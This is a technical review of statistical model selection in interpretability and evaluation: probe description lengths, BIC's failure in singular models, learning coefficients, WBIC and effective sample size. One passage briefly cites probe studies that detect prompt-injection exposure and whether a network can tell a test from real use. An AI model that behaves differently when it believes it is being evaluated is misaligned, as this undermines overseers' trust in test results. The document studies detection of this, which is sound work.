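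The online code transmits the labels in blocks, without sending the probe's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained probe, and the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using it. Both then train the probe on those labels, the sender uses the trained probe to encode the next block, and they repeat this with increasingly large blocks. The code is shorter when the probe needs fewer labels to learn to predict the rest.

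Voita and Titov used about 950,000 labelled words and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for the real and control tasks, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
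| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take much longer to describe. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational method also pruned the probe during training. At layer 1, it reduced the inputs to the second and third weight layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. This supports their claim that description length removes the need to search by hand for a suitable probe size.

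The online code length can also separate a trained network from an untrained one. On a different part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for the same layer with random weights, while the online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one.

The probe in the main experiment has about 2.07 million weights. BIC's penalty, converted to bits, would be ½ log₂ n per weight, or about 20.5 million bits in total. Sending the labels without a probe takes about 5.1 million bits, so BIC would reject a probe that shortens the message about sixtyfold.

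This may seem odd, because online codes have the same penalty as BIC in theory. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, summarise the result: if the model is correct, an online code based on maximum likelihood is longer than the best fixed code in the model by

(k/2) ln n + a bounded amount, in nats.

But this describes what happens as n grows with k fixed. Voita and Titov's experiment has more weights than examples, and training never determines most of them, so the online code is far shorter than the asymptotic formula suggests.

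The formula also changes if the model is wrong. For one-parameter exponential families, Grünwald and Kotłowski explain that the cost becomes

½ × (true variance / variance under the model) × ln n.

If counts vary three times as much as a Poisson model allows, the online code has an overhead of 1.5 ln n, while a Bayesian code's overhead is still 0.5 ln n. For nearly every such family, provably no online code that predicts with a single member of the model can avoid this problem in general, although slightly spreading out the predictions fixes it. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* suggests that online codes are therefore typically worse than Bayesian ones for choosing between models that do not overlap. These theorems do not cover probes, but a probe is rarely a correct model of its labels, so a small difference in online code length is weak evidence.

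### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* argues that description length and evidence both depend on the prior, so a researcher could choose a prior that favours her preferred probe. Pimentel and colleagues instead plot accuracy against complexity and keep each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. They compare representations by the area under the frontier these probes form. For linear probes, their main measure of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values. For neural probes, they measure complexity by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

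Tuning λ to maximise the evidence answers part of the objection, because the researcher no longer chooses the prior's width, though she still chooses its shape and which weights share a λ. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* replies that the frontier also depends on a choice of complexity measure.

FastText beat BERT in some cases under both approaches, but the researchers drew different conclusions. With the nuclear norm, fastText and even one-hot vectors, which start out conveying only which word it is, gave better part-of-speech probes than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary built from the training set was already 72% to 87% accurate, depending on the language, so context could add little. They recommended harder tasks, such as recovering the whole grammatical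 tree of a sentence. On that task, BERT had a larger area than fastText in four of five languages, all but Marathi.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* treats fastText's wins as real findings. The two interpretations are compatible, because a fixed vector per word can be the best input for an easy task without encoding more grammatical information than BERT does.

### Rankings that depend on the amount of data

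In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney and colleagues object that validation loss and description length can rank the same representations differently as the dataset grows. They measured both in nats when probing three ELMo layers for parts of speech.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
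| Description length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Validation loss, 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest description with few examples and by far the longest with many. On MNIST, one of three representations had the lowest validation loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936.

Validation loss and description length can also select different probes on the same layer. As before, assume that after i examples, the loss of a probe with k effective parameters is about k/(2i) nats above its eventual loss, but never worse than guessing. Suppose a linear probe has 50 effective parameters and an eventual loss of 0.30, and a neural probe has 500 and 0.25. The neural probe has the lower validation loss after about 4,500 examples, but the shorter description only after about 19,300. Between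 those sizes the two criteria select different probes, because description length includes the poor predictions the neural probe made while it was learning.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε in advance. They then measure the number of examples needed to reach it and the surplus description length, which is the loss above ε summed over training. With ε = 0.1, ELMo's layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 never reached the target. With 461 examples the method gives only lower bounds, from which a researcher can see that she has too little data to decide.

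But which probe wins can depend on ε. In the example above, if ε is 0.32, the linear probe reaches it after 1,250 examples and the neural probe after about 3,600. If ε is 0.28, only the neural probe reaches it. Someone building a detector may know what loss she can tolerate, but a researcher asking how a network represents grammar has no obvious target.

The Bayesian evidence also depends on n, and should, because a small dataset may not justify a complicated probe that a larger one would. This becomes a problem when a researcher presents the result as a permanent fact about the network. Repeating the comparison on subsets of the data would show whether the ranking has settled.

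### What researchers use now

Researchers still used control tasks in 2025 and 2026, mainly to check probes they had chosen in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe performance, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original design for parts of speech. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts a linear probe's selectivity from that of a neural probe with 64 hidden units. It interprets a negative difference as a sign that the neural probe's extra capacity picked up spurious correlations.

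*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a network's written reasoning into a direct answer will make that answer correct. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one network and 0.26 in the other.

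Description length also remains usable where the BIC's large-sample approximation fails. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes it with the online code, updating the probe after every ten examples, and cites earlier work in which variational codes were much looser.

Recent papers mostly choose between linear and neural probes by comparing held-out scores. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports a mean AUROC of 0.964 for linear probes and 0.897 for neural probes with residual connections. All the probes had the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, so the neural ones may have needed different settings. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tested seven neural probes for predicting a network's reward during training. The best had a slightly lower average error than a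 linear probe (0.117 against 0.124), but none had a higher correlation with the true values, and the linear probe took much less compute to refit.

Some researchers consider only linear probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 of them, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, to detect whether a network can tell a test from real use. For each training set, it kept the probe with the highest AUROC on another dataset, then compared these probes with random directions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* also tried non-linear probes, but kept linear ones because both kinds showed the same pattern across layers.

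These results suggest that a linear probe is often good enough for a detector. They do not contradict the earlier finding that neural probes usually had the highest evidence on grammatical tasks, because the networks and tasks are different and few of the recent comparisons tune each probe's regularisation as thoroughly as the earlier work did.

### Evidence for a probe and use by the network

High evidence for a probe does not show that the network uses the property, because the evidence depends only on the labels, the activations at one layer and the probe. If we replaced all the later layers with random ones, the evidence would stay the same, even though the network could no longer do anything useful with the information.

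Ivanova and colleagues point out that a flexible enough decoder must be able to decode from the retina anything that the brain can recognise in an image, even though the retina does not recognise objects. They also cite an experiment in which researchers added a property at random to half of a network's inputs, and probes could decode it although it was irrelevant to the task. They note that nobody has shown systematically that simple probes are a better guide to what a network uses.

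The evidence also compares probes only for a given set of labels. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Only neural probes worked, so with enough data the evidence would have favoured a neural probe. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the squares are labelled empty, mine or theirs, relative to the player to move. Whether a piece is black depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two. The neural probe was the right choice for the original labels, even though the network represented the board linearly in terms of mine and theirs.

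Even an intervention leaves some doubt about which layer processes the information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm the network's performance even if the network processes parts of speech several layers later.

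## Estimating success over repeated attempts: mixtures with redundant parameters

Elicitation models have far fewer parameters than neural probes, but BIC can still penalise them too heavily. Tironi and colleagues use such models to predict how a network will do over 60 attempts at a problem when the evaluator can run only five.

They predict Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds; Pass^k, the probability that all k succeed; and AUC@k, the average of Pass@1 to Pass@k. Here k is the number of attempts, not parameters. An evaluator with at least k trials per problem can estimate Pass@k without a model, as the share of k-trial subsets that contain a success. With fewer trials, she could plug each problem's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − rate)^k, but the result is badly biased. If the network solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that its first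 five attempts all fail. The estimate of Pass@60 from those five attempts is then zero, although the true value is 95%.

The beta-binomial model reduces this bias by estimating how success rates vary across problems. If they follow a Beta distribution with shape parameters α and β, the probability of y successes in t trials is

(t choose y) × B(α + y, β + t − y) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function. Maximum likelihood fits α and β to the counts for all problems at once, and then

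Pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

for any k, even one larger than t. A mixture of H Beta distributions has 2H shape parameters and H − 1 free weights, or 3H − 1 parameters. Tironi and colleagues fit mixtures of one to four components and keep the one with the lowest BIC, taking n to be the number of problems.

The number of components can matter when predicting success over many attempts. Under a single Beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α), so the prediction for 60 attempts depends heavily on how many problems have success rates near zero. A group of problems that the network almost never solves may need its own component.

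### Predictions from five trials

Tironi and colleagues used 104 combinations of network and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per problem. They fitted the mixture to a random subset of the trials and compared its predictions with estimates from all 80. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when predicting Pass^60 and AUC@60 from five trials. The last column covers fits to between 5 and 80 trials.

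| Benchmarks | Combinations | Problems in each | Plug-in error | Mixture error | Fits where BIC chose one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions | 80 | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 | 98% |
| Five other mathematics competitions | 20 | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 | 93% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 4 | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 | 43% |

The median combination needed 15 trials per problem with the mixture and 35 with the plug-in estimate to get within three points of the reference at 60 attempts. The mixture has this advantage only when extrapolating. Once each problem had as many trials as the attempts being predicted, the model-free estimate was more accurate than the mixture on all three collections, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using it then.

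They also computed 95% intervals from five trials for 20 networks on one competition, and every interval contained the reference value. This is a weak test because the intervals allow for chance in which 30 problems the competition set, but the reference value is based on the same 30 problems. We would therefore expect more than 95% of the intervals to contain it.

BIC chose one component in 95% of all fits and never chose four. The competition results therefore mostly describe the ordinary beta-binomial model. On SuperGPQA, BIC chose one component in every fit with five trials, but at least two in 75% of fits with 35 or more trials.

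Tironi and colleagues probably doubt BIC because the information matrix can be close to singular when a component has a very small weight or nearly coincides with another, a problem described in an appendix on the intervals. Five trials per problem are also too few to determine the eight parameters of a three-component mixture, however many problems there are. The number of successes has only six possible values, and their probabilities must sum to one, so the data can determine at most five parameters.

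### When the second component is redundant

Suppose one Beta distribution is enough to describe the data. A mixture of two can reproduce it by giving the second component zero weight, in which case that component's shape parameters can take any values. It can also give both components the same shape parameters, and then the weight can take any value. Changing these unconstrained parameters doesn't affect the fit, so the log-likelihood has zero curvature in those directions and the Gaussian integral used to derive BIC is infinite.

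The simplest example is a mixture of two normal distributions,

(1 − a) N(0, 1) + a N(b, 1),

fitted to data that come from N(0, 1). It has two parameters, the weight a and the position b. Dividing its density by the true one gives

1 + a(exp(bx − b²/2) − 1) ≈ 1 + abx

when b is small. The KL divergence is approximately half the average square of the departure from 1, so

D(a, b) ≈ ½ a²b².

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameter values form a cross instead of a single point. At the centre of the cross, all the second derivatives are zero.

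The evidence depends on how much of the prior range fits the data. With n observations, that is roughly the region where n times the divergence D is below 1. If the prior is uniform on the square where a and b lie between 0 and 1, this region covers about 18% of the square for n = 1,000. If the divergence were ½(a² + b²), as in an ordinary two-parameter problem, it would cover only 0.16%. BIC assumes that the region shrinks with n as it does in the ordinary problem, so its penalty is too heavy here.

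### The learning coefficient

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe this shrinkage in general. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter values whose divergence is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. (λ is the standard symbol and is unrelated to regularisation strength.) With k parameters and positive curvature in every direction, λ = k/2 and m = 1. In the example, the region where ab is below a small number δ has area δ(1 + ln 1/δ), and δ is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

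Models that lack positive curvature somewhere, or in which different parameter values give the same distribution, are called singular. Sumio Watanabe worked out how their evidence behaves in large samples:

ln Z = ln L(θ₀) − λ ln n + (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded amount,

where θ₀ is a parameter value that gives the true distribution. The theorem assumes independent observations and a log-likelihood that can be expanded in power series, among other conditions. Multiplying by −2 puts the penalty on BIC's scale:

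2λ ln n − 2(m − 1) ln ln n.

For λ = k/2 and m = 1 this is k ln n, as in BIC. In the example it is ln n − 2 ln ln n, or about 3.0 for 1,000 observations, while BIC's penalty is 13.8. The bounded amount is small here, because integrating exp(−na²b²/2) over the square gives a penalty of 3.6. With a million observations, the leading penalty is 8.6 and BIC's is 27.6. BIC's excess therefore grows with the number of observations, while the error from ignoring the prior stays the same size.

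Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, checked the theory by simulation. Their model was a mixture of two normals with three parameters, a weight and two means. They generated 200 datasets at each of several sizes between 50 and 100, and computed the model's evidence for each dataset with ten million draws from the prior. When the data came from two well-separated components, twice the log evidence, relative to the likelihood of the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit of ln n, close to BIC's 3. When the data came from one normal distribution, it fell by only 1.62, close to the predicted 1.5.

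The 1.5 corresponds to a learning coefficient of ¾. Changing the overall mean raises the divergence at second order, which contributes ½ to the coefficient. Moving the two means apart while keeping the overall mean fixed raises the divergence only at fourth order, which contributes the remaining ¼.

BIC's parameter count is therefore right when both components are needed and too high when one is enough. The excess penalty favours the smaller candidate when that candidate is true, and Drton and Plummer note that BIC is consistent in many singular problems. But its implied probabilities are overconfident, and it is slow to add a component that is real but small or close to another.

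### Redundant hidden units

Neural probes are singular for the same reason. Suppose a hidden unit contributes a·tanh(bx) to a prediction, but the true contribution is zero. For small b, tanh(bx) ≈ bx, so with normal noise of variance one the divergence is about ½a²b² times the average of x², which has the same form as the earlier example. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves bounds for networks with one hidden layer, and its theorem gives exactly λ = ½ and m = 2 for this unit.

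A unit with 768 inputs has 768 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the unit is unnecessary, its outgoing weight can be set to zero and the incoming weights can then take any value, so the unit adds at most ½ to the learning coefficient. With 10,000 examples, it adds at most 9.2 to the leading penalty, compared with about 7,083 in BIC.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use this to rebut the argument that large neural networks must have low evidence because they have so many parameters. The argument relies on a Laplace approximation that does not apply to such networks. If some setting of the weights gives the true distribution, the learning coefficient λ is at most k/2 and may be far smaller. Murfet and colleagues interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number. This differs from the effective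 number defined earlier for regularised probes, which depends on the curvature at one fit and the strength of the penalty.

### WBIC

Watanabe's formula can't be used directly, because the learning coefficient depends on the unknown true distribution. His paper *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proposes a criterion, WBIC, that avoids this problem. It is calculated by raising the likelihood L to the power 1/ln n, multiplying by the prior, drawing parameter values from the resulting distribution, and averaging −ln L over the draws. With 1,000 observations the power is 0.145, so this distribution is much broader than the ordinary posterior.

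The method works because this average equals −ln Z exactly at some power between 0 and 1, and that power approaches 1/ln n as n grows. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) explains that WBIC has a practical advantage because it needs samples at only one power, while a standard alternative needs them at many.

A researcher using WBIC has to specify a prior and check that the sampler has explored all the parameter values that fit well. Variational Bayes, which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution, is faster than sampling but isn't a safe replacement. According to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), using it changes the coefficient of ln n in singular models.

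*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that WBIC's expected value includes the λ ln n term but not the ln ln n term. In the example with 1,000 observations, WBIC's leading penalty is therefore 6.9, half of BIC's 13.8 but more than twice the correct 3.0.

Someone who only wants good predictions may not need to estimate the evidence. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) distinguishes WBIC from the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates predictive loss and remains valid for singular models. Predicting Pass@60 is closer to WAIC's purpose, since the true number of components matters little in itself.

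### Singular BIC

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC needs no sampling, but it does need known learning coefficients. Choosing these is circular, because the coefficient for a two-component mixture depends on whether one component is enough, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Estimating the coefficient from the fitted parameters doesn't help, because a fitted weight is almost never exactly zero. The estimate is therefore nearly always k/2, which gives BIC again.

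They instead average over the possibilities. For two nested candidates that are equally plausible beforehand, let Z₁ be BIC's approximation to the evidence for the smaller one. Let A₁ be the approximate evidence for the larger candidate if the smaller is true, and A₂ its approximate evidence if the larger is needed. Singular BIC then uses the Z₂ that solves

Z₂ = (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂).

This is a quadratic equation with one positive solution. With more candidates, the researcher solves one such equation for each, starting from the smallest.

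In the example, A₁ is the larger candidate's maximised likelihood times ln n/√n, and A₂ is the same likelihood divided by n. If the mixture improves the fit to 1,000 observations by 3 nats, BIC gives a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of N(0, 1), while singular BIC gives 1.7 in favour of the mixture. BIC favours the mixture only if it improves the fit by more than 6.9 nats, compared with 2.2 nats for singular BIC.

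Suppose a second component does exist, with a weight of 10% and a mean half a standard deviation away. Ignoring the gain from fitting noise, the average improvement in fit reaches singular BIC's threshold at about 1,800 observations and BIC's at about 6,400. Because its threshold is lower, singular BIC will also accept more components that aren't real.

Drton and Plummer's simulations suggest that this is often a good trade. In one, which resembles the evaluation problem, each observation was a count of successes in 30 trials, and the success rate was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. BIC tended to choose too few components, and singular BIC identified all four at smaller sample sizes. In another simulation, a 10 × 15 matrix of regression coefficients had rank 5. With 300 observations, BIC chose a rank of 3 or 4 in virtually every dataset, while singular BIC chose the correct rank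 in the vast majority. With 1,000 observations, each criterion was wrong in two of 200 datasets. WBIC's chosen ranks varied more, but Drton and Plummer used default priors and expected tuning to improve its performance.

Exact learning coefficients are unavailable for many mixtures, but upper bounds are often easy to find and can be used in the same equations. In Tironi and colleagues' two-component mixture, suppose one component is enough and the second has zero weight. Then only the weight and the first component's two shape parameters affect the distribution when changed individually, so the learning coefficient is at most 3/2, whereas BIC assumes 5/2. Drton and Plummer obtain the same bound for mixtures of normals with unknown means and variances.

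| Problems | Improvement in −2 ln L needed under BIC | Needed under singular BIC, with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| 3,600 | 24.6 | 9.6 |

Singular BIC might therefore have selected two components for some of the fits that have one. The bound assumes that the prior density is positive for weights at and near zero. With only five parameters, an evaluator could also avoid the large-sample formula by computing the evidence directly from prior draws, as Drton and Plummer did in their first simulation.

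### Small samples are a separate problem

Redundant parameters make BIC's penalty too large no matter how much data there is. With a small sample, the large-sample formulas may be inaccurate even if every parameter is needed, and the error can go in either direction.

On the competition benchmarks, BIC has too few observations as well as an excess penalty. With 30 problems, a two-component mixture has six observations per parameter and a four-component mixture has fewer than three, so replacing the penalty with a smaller multiple of ln 30 would not make the formula reliable. SuperGPQA has 720 problems per parameter for the two-component mixture, so the excess penalty is the more likely source of error there. Yet the single component that BIC chose with five trials predicted success over 60 attempts to within 1.4 points on average, so any missing component had little effect on the prediction.

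*Latent States in Neural Networks*, the July 2026 study that used BIC on network weights, is a clearer case of too little data. It trained classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, with ten random seeds per period. It reduced each classifier's weights to three numbers and averaged each number over the seeds. It then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the weights pass through a series of unobserved states, and allowed the sequence only to stay in its current state or move to the next.

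Each state has three means and three variances, and each state except the last has a probability of moving on. The model chosen for Reddit has 11 states and therefore 76 parameters, but the final fit used only 35 averaged points. The model for Yelp has 16 states and 111 parameters, for 56 points. The likelihood can also become very high when a state covers only one or two points, because the state's variances can shrink. This may be why BIC chose nearly the largest number of states allowed, whereas an excessive penalty would have led it to choose too few.

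The Yelp model also has a redundant state. The most probable sequence never reaches the sixteenth state, so a model with 15 states should fit almost equally well and, with n = 56, should have a BIC about 28 points lower. Either the search missed the best fit with 15 states, or the study computed BIC from the separate seeds rather than the averages used in the final fit.

The study checked its chosen number of states by predicting the weights from a held-out seed. Those weights come from the same periods, so the check can show whether the pattern recurs when the classifiers are retrained, but not whether the number of states is right for the timeline. In a more informative comparison, classifiers did better on other periods in the same state than on periods in different states. Cutting the timeline into equal blocks reproduced 95% of this advantage for Reddit and 91% for Yelp, so the exact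 boundaries added little.

### Learning coefficients of whole networks

Interpretability researchers also use learning coefficients to study a network directly, treating it as a statistical model of its training data. The local learning coefficient applies the volume definition to a small neighbourhood of the trained weights. Kurumadani summarises some of this work. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a transformer during training and used changes in the coefficient to identify developmental stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal computation. Wang and colleagues computed versions of the coefficient for parts of a network to study how attention heads specialise.

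The usual estimator of λ comes from WBIC. If w* is the trained setting of the weights, WBIC exceeds −ln L(w*) by about λ ln n, so dividing the difference by ln n estimates λ. The estimator adds a penalty on distance from w* to keep the samples nearby. It draws them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which computes each step from a small batch of data and adds noise. SGLD is fast enough for large networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution.

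Furman and Lau found that the estimator agreed closely with a slower, more exact sampler in a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices without any non-linear step, because exact learning coefficients are known for them. The estimates matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Furman and Lau caution that this match does not establish accuracy for non-linear networks, for which there were no exact values to compare.

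In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient for models with two parameters, if the divergence can be replaced by a suitable polynomial. They applied it to small networks that square their activations and repeat the same 2 × 2 weight matrix at every layer, with all the weights at zero.

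| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

BIC would use k/2 = 1 in every row, so even the worst estimate is closer to the exact coefficient than BIC's value is. But all the estimates are too low, and the error grows with depth. The estimates would also mislead a researcher who only wanted to compare networks, because the exact coefficient falls by a factor of 31 between one layer and five, while the estimate falls by a factor of about 110.

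These networks are extreme cases, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout, although they note that the method is sensitive to them. The chains may have been too short. Each took 10,000 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵, so random noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.3, and in the deeper networks the loss stays almost flat over a wider region than that. Exact values from small models like these could help researchers choose better settings before applying the estimator to networks whose true coefficients are unknown.

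## Counting the abilities behind safety benchmarks: what counts as an observation

BIC's penalty, k ln n, depends on the number of observations, n, which in many evaluations can be counted in more than one way. An evaluator who puts thousands of questions to more than a hundred networks could treat each network, each answer, or each company that built the networks as an observation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to find out how many separate abilities lie behind eight safety benchmarks, and on their data BIC gives a different number of abilities for each way of counting observations.

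### One ability or several

The two-parameter model described earlier, σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)), gives each network a single ability. The multidimensional form gives each network D abilities, so the chance of the rewarded answer becomes

σ(a_j1 θ_m1 + … + a_jD θ_mD + c_j).

The loading a_jd measures how strongly ability d affects the answer to question j, and c_j measures how easy the question is. When D = 1, this reduces to the two-parameter model, with c_j = −a_j b_j.

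For each network, the fit computes the probability of the complete set of answers at given abilities, then averages this probability over a standard normal distribution of the unobserved abilities. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum with one term per network. As in the one-ability fits, a prior keeps the loadings finite.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with one to four abilities to 134 networks' answers to 5,055 questions. They also computed a held-out log-likelihood by five-fold cross-validation, leaving out whole networks. Each gain below is in nats, relative to the row above it.

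| Abilities | Gain in training log-likelihood | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 17,995 | 14,718 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 11,297 | 6,794 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 7,396 | 2,286 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

BIC was lowest at two abilities. AIC and held-out likelihood were still improving at four, the largest number tried, although the held-out gains were shrinking.

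The researchers based their main conclusion on a separate factor analysis. They fitted a one-ability model to each benchmark, which gave eight scores per network, and looked for common factors in those scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Three was the smallest number to pass the usual threshold on a standard measure of fit. A comparison with random data gave three factors in one version and two in another. The researchers settled on three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but concede that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three from their data.

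### Networks, answers or developers

The published BIC values imply n = 134, the number of networks. Each additional ability adds about 5,055 loadings, so its penalty is about (5,055/2) ln n nats. The researchers' full list of 192 networks comes from 36 developers, so a third way of counting observations could be by developer.

| What counts as an observation | n | Penalty per ability, in nats | BIC's choice |
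|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 677,370 | 33,900 | 1 |
| Networks | 134 | 12,400 | 2 |
| Developers | 36 | 9,100 | 3 |

With these training likelihoods, BIC selects three abilities when n is between 19 and 87, and two when n is between 88 and about 1,240.

Counting answers is the easiest option to rule out. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)*, point out that Schwarz's n counts whole vectors of measurements, and that counting every entry is a common mistake. In their example of estimating the means of many groups with r measurements each, the sample size for each mean is r, however many groups there are. Likewise, only 134 answers bear directly on the loadings of any one question. Adding questions brings more answers, but also more loadings to estimate.

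If the networks were independent, n = 134 would therefore fit the derivation best. But k would still be a problem, because it grows with the number of questions. Bayarri and colleagues cite an example with two measurements per group, where BIC's penalty for each mean is ln 2 = 0.69. An unnecessary mean lowers −2 ln L by 1 on average, which is more than the penalty, so with enough groups BIC wrongly prefers separate means. With 134 networks the penalty per loading is 4.9, and the greater risk is that BIC is too strict.

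A second comparison by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that it is. They tested whether questions need separate discriminations or could all share one. BIC preferred a shared value on seven of the eight benchmarks, although the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, separate values lowered −2 ln L by about 4.1 per question, well above the 1 expected by chance but below BIC's penalty of 5.1. They attributed BIC's preference for a shared value to the size of its penalty and kept separate discriminations.

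Bayarri and colleagues recommend averaging over any parameters that come from a common distribution and counting only the parameters of that distribution. If the discriminations on HarmBench come from one bell curve, the only new parameter is the curve's width. In a rough calculation that treats the estimates as normal, adding this parameter improves −2 ln L by about 490 for a penalty of 5.1. Treating the loadings the same way favours four abilities over three by about 2,200 nats, in line with the held-out likelihood. BIC's choice of two abilities therefore depends on treating the 5,055 loadings as unrelated.

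### Effective sample size

The 134 networks are not independent either. Five developers built 100 of the 192 networks on the full list, and 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two entries appeared to be the same network under different names.

Statisticians handle such data by estimating an effective sample size. Suppose there are m clusters of r observations, and any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ. Jones (2011), in *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data*, replaces n in BIC with

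n_eff = m r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size equals the total number of observations when ρ = 0 and the number of clusters when ρ = 1. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* applies the same formula to heart cells. With 20 cells from each of 10 animals and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal, the 200 cells count as about 19 independent observations.

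For other patterns of correlation, Jones adds up the entries of the inverse of each cluster's correlation matrix. If the correlation is ρ between neighbours in a series and fades geometrically with distance, a series of r observations counts as

1 + (r − 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

*The Effective Sample Size* (Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi, 2014) proposes a definition of effective sample size for linear models in general, which allows a different value for each parameter. *Lecture 7* (Berger, 2012) works through several cases, including regression on a single variable x without an intercept, where the effective sample size is the sum of x² divided by the largest x². For the rare SAE latent discussed earlier, active on 1% of 1,024 examples, this gives about 10, which is the number of informative examples.

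Using the wrong n can cause errors that more data won't fix. Berger discusses a case in which each new observation adds less information about a parameter than the one before, so the total information grows only as ln n. If the parameter is small but not zero, ordinary BIC ends up leaving it out however much data we collect. Replacing n with the effective sample size removes the problem.

There is no single convention for counting observations in clustered data. Jones reports that the statistical package SAS used the number of clusters if the model included correlation and the number of observations otherwise. Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), in *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, derive a version of BIC that depends on which parameters vary between clusters, as an alternative to the several versions found in software. *Modeling Dependence Structures for Response Times in a Bayesian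 Framework* calls the total number of observations a safe choice, but it is safe only in that a larger n makes BIC stricter. On the safety benchmarks, BIC with this n would reject a second ability that raised the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718 nats.

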